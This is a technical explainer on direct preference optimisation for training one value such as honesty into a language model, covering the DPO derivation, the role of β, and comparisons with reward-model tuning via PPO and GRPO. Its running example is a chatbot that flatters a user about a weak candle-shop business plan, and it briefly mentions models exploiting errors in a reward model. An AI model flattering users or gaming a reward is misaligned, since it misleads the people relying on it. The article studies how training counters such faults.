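# Direct preference optimisation for a single value: how it works, how it compares with reward models, and what else it changes

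## What does it mean to train one value into a language model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison holds a prompt and two answers to it, one labelled better than the other, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and developers adopted it as a cheap way to make chatbots more helpful in general. Researchers have since used it for narrower goals, building comparisons in which the better answer is the more honest or more empathetic one, then examining how the model has changed. Here, training a value into a model means making it more likely to produce answers that express that value.

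### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability; the software draws a token, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

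Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi$ the model, which assigns a probability to each answer it could give. If a user asked it the same question a hundred times, it might flatter the user in eighty replies and criticise in twenty. Every kind of training changes proportions like these.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token in web pages, books and code. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model does little except continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" continued with George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida. A model with further training named Bush in one sentence, mentioned his two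 terms in another, and stopped.

That further training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or stronger models write example answers to instructions, and the model learns to reproduce them. It picks up the question-and-answer format and other patterns in the examples.

SFT gives a model only examples to imitate, while a preference pair also includes one to avoid. The pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. People or, increasingly, other models assign the labels. Preference pairs are appealing partly because judging is easier than writing. For example, most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

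Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer and learns to score chosen answers above rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that SFT produced.

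In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard to follow pretraining with SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. DPO replaces the last two steps with one, training the language model directly on preference pairs. It still follows SFT, and *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason, that this order makes training more stable and the finished model perform better. By 2025, many recipes also included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Whether a piece of feedback was candid enough can't be checked against an answer key, so example answers and preference pairs remain the natural way to teach a value.

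### A weak business plan

Suppose a user wants to leave a salaried job to open a candle shop, and asks a chatbot for comments on the business plan. The plan is weak. It assumes, without giving a reason, that sales will double every month for a year, and it leaves out rent.

One answer candidly names both gaps, shows that the shop loses money at realistic sales, and suggests trying a market stall before signing a lease. The other flatters the user by praising their passion, calling the forecast ambitious and offering slogans. If honesty is the value to be trained, the candid answer is the chosen one and the flattering answer is the rejected one. A training set for honesty consists of thousands of such pairs on many different subjects.

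The example is close to what developers ask of their models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Andy Liu et al., 2026) draws 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. One is telling people unwelcome truths frankly but tactfully, even when they care a great deal about the matter and may take it badly. Another is giving honest feedback on creative work when false praise is tempting.

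### Helpfulness is a verdict on many qualities at once

A rater who is now asked which of the two answers is more *helpful* has to weigh several things. The candid answer is more accurate, but the flattering one is warmer and quicker to read, and the user may have wanted slogans. The rater then gives a single label, which doesn't show how they weighed these qualities. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) identified the same problem in the open datasets of the time. They did not specify what made one answer more helpful than another, so a model could learn to prefer long answers just because raters had tended to choose them.

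Their remedy was to have annotators score several qualities separately, and the follow-up dataset gives some idea of what a helpfulness score reflects. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), by Wang, Dong and colleagues, annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. Helpfulness correlated almost perfectly with correctness (0.94), moderately with coherence (0.50), weakly with complexity (0.18) and hardly at all with verbosity (0.06). These figures come from one set of guidelines and one pool of annotators, and the correlations are different elsewhere.

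Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, pulled the seeing and the weighing apart on a much larger scale. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers and had 21 language models act as judges, choosing an overall winner for each pair and also comparing the two answers on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. They then modelled each judge's overall choice as a weighted sum:

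$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) \approx \sigma(b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

The list $\mathbf{d}$ records which answer has more of each attribute, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weight the judge puts on each attribute, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Judges mostly agreed about $\mathbf{d}$. Even when two judges picked different winners, their attribute comparisons matched 85.9% of the time. This figure excludes two judges that were badly swayed by the order of the answers. On one pair of replies about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, yet all 19 found the same reply more specific. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a very small sample of 21 contested cases, with 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% on the attributes. The weights differed from judge to judge. For example, one of Google's Gemma models put more weight on empathy than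 on correctness.

A helpfulness label depends on the whole sum, while a single-value label depends on only one entry of $\mathbf{d}$. The honesty label on the business-plan pair indicates that the candid answer is more honest, but not how warm, long or detailed a good answer should be.

Single-value labels are less clean than that suggests. Agreement varied widely across attributes, and when judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Whether criticism of a business plan counts as honest depends partly on whether it is true, so some of that disagreement carries over to judgements of honesty.

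The two kinds of label also often conflict. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) took four public preference datasets and, for each value they studied, kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it. For honesty this left 31,483 pairs. In 17,197 of them, about 55%, the honest answer had originally been labelled as rejected, so the researchers swapped the labels. They used a language model to detect the values, and it makes mistakes, but in 84% of a sample of the cases where it detected honesty, at least one of three human annotators did too. The swaps don't show that the original raters disliked honesty, because the honest answer may have lost on other grounds, as one would expect if helpfulness is a weighted sum.

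There is some evidence that the flattering reply in the example would do well on an overall vote. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) estimated which features of an answer are associated with winning in seven preference datasets, holding length constant. In one of them, Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out critique had a win rate 12 points higher. This is a correlation in one dataset. The researchers caution that the feature may not have caused the votes, but a model trained on those votes can still learn the pattern.

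### Why anyone would train one value alone

A developer might train a single value to shape a model's character, even though commercial models have to satisfy many values together. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models into 11 personas, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. Each of these three personas combines several traits, but one trait dominates, and a developer who wants a warmer or blunter assistant is asking for something similar. Training a single value can also be a way to correct a fault. Lambert lists sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, among the known side effects of preference training, and pairs like the business-plan one are an obvious thing to try against it.

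Researchers often train a single value so that they can isolate its effects. If a model trained on twenty values at once becomes more agreeable, they can't tell which value caused the change. Andy Liu et al. therefore trained a separate copy of each base model for each value, so that they could trace any change in the other values back to the one they had trained.

### Stance, trait and action

Showing that training strengthened honesty requires a way to measure honesty. Psychologists mostly use questionnaires. Arora and colleagues argue that these suit chatbots badly, because agreeing or disagreeing with "I enjoy the pleasures of life" presupposes an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and the answer reveals little about how a chatbot will talk to its users. The three main studies all assess what the model writes instead, but they measure different things in it.

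Bhatia and colleagues measure *stance*, the side a model takes on a contested question. They assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of each probability across its answers, so a model averaging 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose on immigration has a pro-immigration value. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

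Arora and colleagues treat a value as a trait that shows in a response's wording. For example, acknowledging the user's feelings counts as empathy, and asking follow-up questions counts as curiosity. They had their models respond to 6,360 prompts on political issues, including requests for essays and raps, and a second language model listed the values expressed in each response. The score is how often the target value appears. Traits that readers take for granted are hard to score this way. When people checked passages that the second model had marked as empathetic, at least one of three annotators agreed in only 38% of cases. The researchers suggest that everyone now expects empathy from a chatbot and notices it only when it is unusually strong.

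Andy Liu et al. measure a model's values through its actions. They draw on the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who defined values as standards that guide action and noted that they become most apparent when challenged. They formally define a value as a function that takes a scenario with two possible actions and returns one of them. They generated scenarios in which two values lead to different actions and kept 11,188 after filtering. A judge model then scored how well the tested model's behaviour fitted each value. The model's score on a value, from 0 to 1, is its average over all the scenarios involving that value.

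In the candle shop example, a model can sound honest without acting honestly. It could open its reply with "I'll be completely frank with you", promise full transparency, and then call the sales forecast bold. A detector working from the wording could well tag that reply as honest. If the user adds that the lease is already signed and that they only want encouragement, the honest reply would still mention the rent, while respecting the user's decision would mean getting on with the launch. If the model just sends slogans, its action score for honesty drops. A detector with an open vocabulary might also miss honest conduct, for example by labelling "You left out rent. Don't sign anything yet" as directness and not listing honesty.

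Stance is even less closely related to honesty. The same flattering model might firmly oppose white lies when asked about them. An honest model could take either side on immigration, so a stance score on that topic doesn't measure honesty.

Real models show gaps of roughly this kind. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on dilemmas posted on Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The models' priorities on the questionnaire correlated with those in their choices at only 0.32. Ignorance does not seem to explain the gap, since four of the models picked the correct option 88.7% of the time when told which value to match. The comparison is a little unfair, because rating descriptions of people and choosing what someone else should do are different tasks. The correlation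 for human participants was not much higher, at 0.41.

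## How does DPO turn pairs of answers into a changed model?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) starts from the same goal as tuning with a reward model and reinforcement learning, but rearranges the mathematics so that no separate reward model is needed.

### The goal: high reward without moving too far

Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ gives a score, the reward, to every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

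$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model gives to prompts from a dataset $D$. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that usually comes straight from SFT, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference:

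$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

All logarithms here are natural. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the reference model gives flattering answers 80 times in 100 and candid ones 20 times, and the trained model gives each half the time, the divergence is about 0.22. The penalty for that change is 0.22 units of reward at β = 1 and 0.022 at β = 0.1.

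The penalty is there because the reward is estimated from a limited set of comparisons. Without it, the model can end up giving only a few answers, which score highly because of mistakes in the reward (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

### The best model for a given reward

This goal has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes out every line of the algebra. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. With the reward moved inside the logarithm, what has to be minimised is the average of

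$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(x,y)},\qquad q(x,y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The values of $q$ look like a set of probabilities, except that they don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum fixes that. The sum is the normalising term

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}q(x,y)$$

and the division gives a proper model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

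The quantity to minimise is now the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained, we only need to minimise the divergence. It reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model for this reward and β.

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For the reference that is candid 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for candid answers and 0 for flattering ones, the best model is candid 40% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5, and practically always at β = 0.1.

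Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ strings of 200 tokens.

### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\rho^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \rho^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

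The log-ratio $\rho^*$ is positive for answers that the best model gives more often than the reference does. Anyone who had the best model could recover the reward from it, except for the term $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons that developers also use to train reward models. It turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater picks the chosen answer $y_c$ over the rejected answer $y_r$:

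$$\Pr(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Inserting the expression for the reward puts $\beta\log Z(x)$ into both halves of the subtraction, and it cancels:

$$\Pr(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\rho^*(x,y_c)-\beta\rho^*(x,y_r)\big)$$

The $Z(x)$ terms cancel only because both answers respond to the same prompt, which makes the terms equal. They would not cancel if a candid reply about candles were paired with a flattering reply about someone's novel.

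What remains is ordinary statistics. The best model is unknown, so the developer puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place (θ stands for its parameters) and adjusts θ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. To do that, the developer minimises the DPO loss, an average over all the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_c)-\rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

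Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the log-ratio for the model in training. Multiplying this log-ratio by β gives the answer's implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if less. DPO still fits a reward model, which is the language model itself, and Lambert calls the common belief that it does away with reward modelling a misunderstanding. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, for any reward function there is an implicit reward that leads to the same preferences and the same best model.

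### One pair with numbers

For each pair, the software needs four numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the trained model and the reference. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. During training, the model only scores existing text and doesn't generate any. Since the reference never changes, a developer can compute its two numbers for every pair in advance, which according to Lambert cuts peak memory by half.

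At the first step of every DPO run, the trained model and the reference are the same, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin, which is the difference between the two implicit rewards, is therefore also zero, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.693$ regardless of the data.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the candid answer and −3 for the flattering one. The candid answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before training, and the flattering one about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.474$.

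The odds of the candid answer against the flattering one have gone up almost 150-fold, but under the formula the chance that a rater would pick the candid answer is still only 62%. For that chance to reach 95%, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 29 instead of 5. Over a few hundred tokens, a shift of only a tenth in each token's log-probability adds up to that much.

### What a training step does

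An optimiser lowers the loss by following its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The optimiser steps against the gradient. The part in the last brackets therefore pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and the weight sets how hard this pair pushes.

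| Margin | Implied chance that a rater picks the chosen answer | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.049 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.05 |

A pair that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round gets nearly full weight in the update, and one that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets almost none. This focuses training on the pairs that the model hasn't yet learned. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model began producing meaningless text.

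The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can keep falling while both answers become less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

### The same push from different starting points

DPO measures change from the reference model, so the same amount of training can leave two models behaving very differently. In a simplified case, a model can give only a candid or a flattering answer. The odds of candour are the probability of the candid answer divided by that of the flattering one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Training that adds 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20.

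| Probability of the candid answer before training | After adding 3 to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 95% |
| 5% | about 51% |
| 0.1% | about 2% |

The margin and the loss are the same in all three rows, so a developer who looked only at the training curves would think all three runs had worked equally well. But the third model would still give a flattering answer 98 times out of 100.

In principle, a strong enough preference can overcome a bad start. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out where perfect training would end up for a single pair:

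$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. At β = 0.1, an α of 57% adds about 3 to the log-odds. An α of 75% adds about 11, which would raise even the model that starts at 0.1% to 98%.

In practice, tuned models rank far fewer pairs correctly than they would with perfect training. Chen and colleagues measured how often such models gave the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one, and for most models it was fewer than 60% of pairs. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, ranked 54% correctly after an adjustment for answer length, whereas the formula gives 98% for perfect training, taking the median over a range of β values. DPO rarely corrected a pair that the reference model had ranked wrongly. These models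 are from 2023 and 2024, but the wrong rankings were hard to correct because of the loss, which has not changed.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trace part of the problem to the weight in the gradient, which shrinks as the model improves on the reference, even if the rejected answer is still more probable. In their example, β is 1, the reference has log-odds of −3 for the chosen answer, and training has raised them to −1. The model still favours the rejected answer by almost 3 to 1, but the weight has dropped to 0.12. At β = 0.1 the same progress would leave the weight at 0.45, so it shrinks much more slowly at the settings most people use.

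The rejected answer often starts out more probable than the chosen one, though. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Yuan and colleagues found this in about 45% of pairs, even under the strongest of three reference models. Length may account for some of these cases, because chosen answers tend to be longer and each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

Developers therefore have a reason to make the desired kind of answer reasonably probable before DPO begins. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide to a fine-tuning service the company is now winding down, recommends SFT on some of the preferred answers first.

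### What β means, and what happens when a developer lowers it

In the derivation, β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. When β is very high, the best model hardly differs from the reference, and as β approaches zero, it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. OpenAI lets customers set β between 0 and 2, where high values favour the model's previous behaviour and low values favour the new preferences. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their experiments and 0.5 for summarisation.

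Many later developers kept β at 0.1. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a smaller value can work better, but that too small a value degrades the model.

In practice, how far DPO moves a model from the reference depends on both β and the size of the training steps. Lambert writes that β fixes this distance, which is true of the optimal model, but an actual run stops before reaching it. The gradient is multiplied by β, so lowering β also shortens each step.

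Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the effect by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of β, with the same learning rate each time and a plain optimiser. The divergence from the reference model rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002, but was close to zero at 0.0005, even though in theory the model should move furthest at the lowest β.

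His explanation is that a pair stops having any practical effect once its gradient falls below some small tolerance τ, because noise drowns it out or the run ends. With Δ for the total change in the log-odds, setting the size of the push equal to τ gives

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If β is at most 2τ, the push is too weak from the first step to move the model. The model moves furthest when β is about 4.6τ, and moves less as β rises above that. In these runs τ was about 0.0006, so the usual β of 0.1 is far above the peak, in the range where lowering β moves the model further. AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size to recent gradients, hides much of this effect until β is very small.

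A developer who lowers β will also see the loss curve flatten, and may wrongly conclude that the model has learned less. In the worked pair, the log-ratios differed by 5, which gave a loss of 0.474 at β = 0.1. A model that had moved as far at β = 0.01 would have a loss of 0.668, barely below the starting value. Kruzhilov found two runs on UltraFeedback that had almost the same validation loss but used different values of β and learning rates. One had moved about three times as far from the reference as the other, and their win rates on a standard chatbot benchmark differed by about 14 points. To compare runs across values of β, a developer has to measure the divergence and read the answers. Dividing the loss by β also helps, since it leaves the best model unchanged and removes the extra β from the gradient.

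### What the derivation assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a single score and that only the difference between two scores affects a rater's choice. It can't represent a group of raters who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Zhao defends the model as a convenient approximation rather than a description of human values. The model probably suits honesty better than helpfulness, since raters weigh the parts of helpfulness differently.

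The derivation also needs enough data to estimate how strong each preference is. Most datasets record only one label per pair, or only the majority verdict, so α is unknown. If the software treats a single label as certain, α is 1 and the formula of Chen and colleagues gives infinite odds. The pair is then never fully learned, and the model stops changing only because its gradient has faded or the run has ended. This matters for single-value DPO because a developer typically labels each pair once, marking one answer as more honest however small the difference.

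The reference model also has to give some probability to every answer that the best model might give. Language models nearly always do, but a particular long answer can be so improbable that training never makes it likely.

The least realistic assumption is that the model can represent the optimum. The derivation treats the probability of each answer as if it could be adjusted without affecting the others. In a real model the answers share parameters, so changing the probability of one changes many others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that when a model can't represent the optimum, DPO finds the closest implicit reward the model can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

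In one example, three answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The model starts with a third of its probability on each, and its single parameter can raise the probability of the best answer only by lowering that of the second-best, and vice versa. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the second-best answer and the worst. The second-best usually wins, so training raises its probability and lowers that of the best answer. At β = 2, the second-best answer gets about 51% of the probability and the best gets 19%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88. This happens even though every label follows the true rewards, and more data of the same kind would not help.

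The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is in models with billions of parameters, which have far more freedom than this one. Gopalan and colleagues did find that, on real language models, a version of DPO designed to correct the problem matched held-out human preferences better than the original. So even if two honesty datasets are correctly labelled and agree completely about which answers are more honest, they can produce different models if they pair those answers differently.

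## How does DPO compare with training a separate reward model?

Tuning with a separate reward model has the same goal as DPO and starts from the same preference pairs, but it takes two stages instead of one and several times as much computing time. In theory, both methods should produce the same model. In most direct comparisons, though, the reward-model method has scored higher, by margins ranging from less than a point to a great deal more.

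### Training through a reward model

To make a reward model, the developer copies the SFT model and replaces its last layer. The original layer converts the network's internal representation of a text, a long list of numbers, into probabilities for the next token. The new layer converts the representation of a prompt and its complete answer into a single number, the reward $r_\phi(x,y)$, where φ stands for the reward model's parameters. Training on the preference pairs then minimises

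$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

This is the DPO loss with $r_\phi$ in place of the implicit reward.

For the second stage the developer needs only prompts, without labels or ready-made answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The language model writes an answer to every prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores the finished answers.
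3. The software subtracts β times the log-ratio between the current model and the reference model. Averaged over many answers, this is the KL penalty.
4. An algorithm such as PPO raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse.

PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) differ in how they estimate the reward to expect. PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. PPO also stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, so that one lucky answer can't change the model too much. GRPO has no value model. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If four replies to the candle-shop owner score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is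 1, so the first reply becomes more probable, the last becomes less probable, and the other two get no push. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists GRPO among several recent methods that drop the value model to save memory.

### What the second stage costs

PPO needs four large networks: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO needs three. DPO needs two, or one if the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.

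The difference in time is larger. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports training times for a 13-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 pairs, using large clusters of Google's TPU chips. DPO took 9 hours, while the reward model took about 10 hours and PPO took 3 days. Generating answers took up more than 95% of the PPO time. Generating them in larger batches cut one 60-hour run to 12 hours, but the average benchmark score fell by 0.6 points. With larger batches, the model learns partly from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself.

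PPO is also easier to get wrong. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied it to a model that could already solve 38.6% of the introductory problems in a programming benchmark. A plain version of PPO lowered that score to 18.0%. Rescaling the training signal, enlarging the batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%.

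When a DPO run fails, the developer has only the pairs, the starting model, β and the learning rate to check. With PPO, the reward model, the value model or the sampling could also be the cause. The developer can test a reward model on its own before starting the second stage, but a higher score on that test may not lead to a better language model. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on a larger mix of data, its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. The language model they trained with it scored 61.6 on average, against 62.2 with the weaker reward model.

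### Why both methods should reach the same model

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that under ideal conditions the second stage gains nothing. If the reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the language model's implicit reward, both methods search the same set of functions with the same loss, so they arrive at the same reward. Each reward has exactly one best language model, given by the formula from which DPO starts. Reinforcement learning therefore has to find the same model that DPO has already found by fitting the implicit reward.

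Fresh answers also can't add information about what raters want, because the reward model that scores them learned those preferences only from the original pairs.

The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a language model that can represent the optimum. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, kept the perfect optimisation and the unlimited data, but let either model be too weak for its job. They worked out which method does better in each case:

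| | Language model can represent the optimum | Language model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Equal | Reward-model-based tuning is at least as good |
| **Reward model can't** | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

Strictly speaking, every real system belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, so the theory can't predict which method will win, though it does suggest what to look for. Shi and colleagues tested it on a small GPT-2 model, treating an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They compared reward-model-based tuning with a form of DPO that trains on fresh answers. Reward-model-based tuning won when they froze the first half of the language model's layers, and DPO won when they instead trained only the last part of the reward model. The same reasoning may explain why DPO beat PPO in a 2023 comparison by Rafailov and colleagues,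 which Shi and colleagues say used a rather weak reward model.

### Fixed answers and fresh ones

Ordinary DPO uses pairs of answers collected before training began. As the model changes, those answers become less like what it would write now. For example, a model may stop flattering people outright but start burying its criticism in the last line, and the original pairs contain no such replies.

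Online DPO is the usual response. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or another judge picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the model on that pair. The developer can do this once, in a few rounds, or continuously.

Swamy and colleagues used online DPO in a controlled test of whether fresh answers matter when training a model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the reward model and the ordinary DPO model on the same human preferences, from the same SFT checkpoint. For online DPO, the language model generated 25 summaries per post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the pair. The loss, settings and number of training steps were the same as for ordinary DPO. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of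 the data. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

This result contradicts the ideal theory, so the paper tests several explanations. A lack of data does not seem to be the reason, since almost tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely changed the result. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of pairs, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the language models that are best for some simple rule, while DPO has to search all language models.

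If that is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and the online round added about 1 point at most. In the second, the score was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary, and the online round added nothing. These are good tests because the results could have contradicted the explanation, but they cover only one task and one family of models. Judging honesty is probably more like judging the ordinary summaries than the two-word ones, because it's easier to check whether a reply mentions the missing rent than to write a useful critique of a business plan.

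Online DPO loses much of DPO's appeal because it needs a judge and spends time generating answers. Shi and colleagues also constructed a theoretical case in which the language model can't represent the optimum and online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO. In another case, where the reward model and the language model are equally limited, online DPO beats both other methods because its new pairs concentrate on answers the model actually gives.

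### Answers that the pairs leave out

The DPO loss compares the two answers in a pair and places no direct limit on any other answer. Xu and colleagues give a minimal example. A model can give three answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The data consist of a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained model's probabilities for those two are $a$ and $b$, the loss is

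$$\mathcal{L}=\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss is lowest whenever $b$ is zero, so a model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises it. PPO's KL penalty rules that model out, because the penalty is infinite when a model gives an answer that the reference never gives.

A real reference model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so the penalty is finite in practice. The methods still differ because PPO keeps sampling from the current model, and its penalty rises if the model drifts towards strange answers. DPO doesn't sample, so its loss doesn't measure this drift.

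Xu and colleagues then showed how much this can matter in practice. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer was the safer one, or the more helpful one if both were safe. The starting model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, and DPO to only 55.4%.

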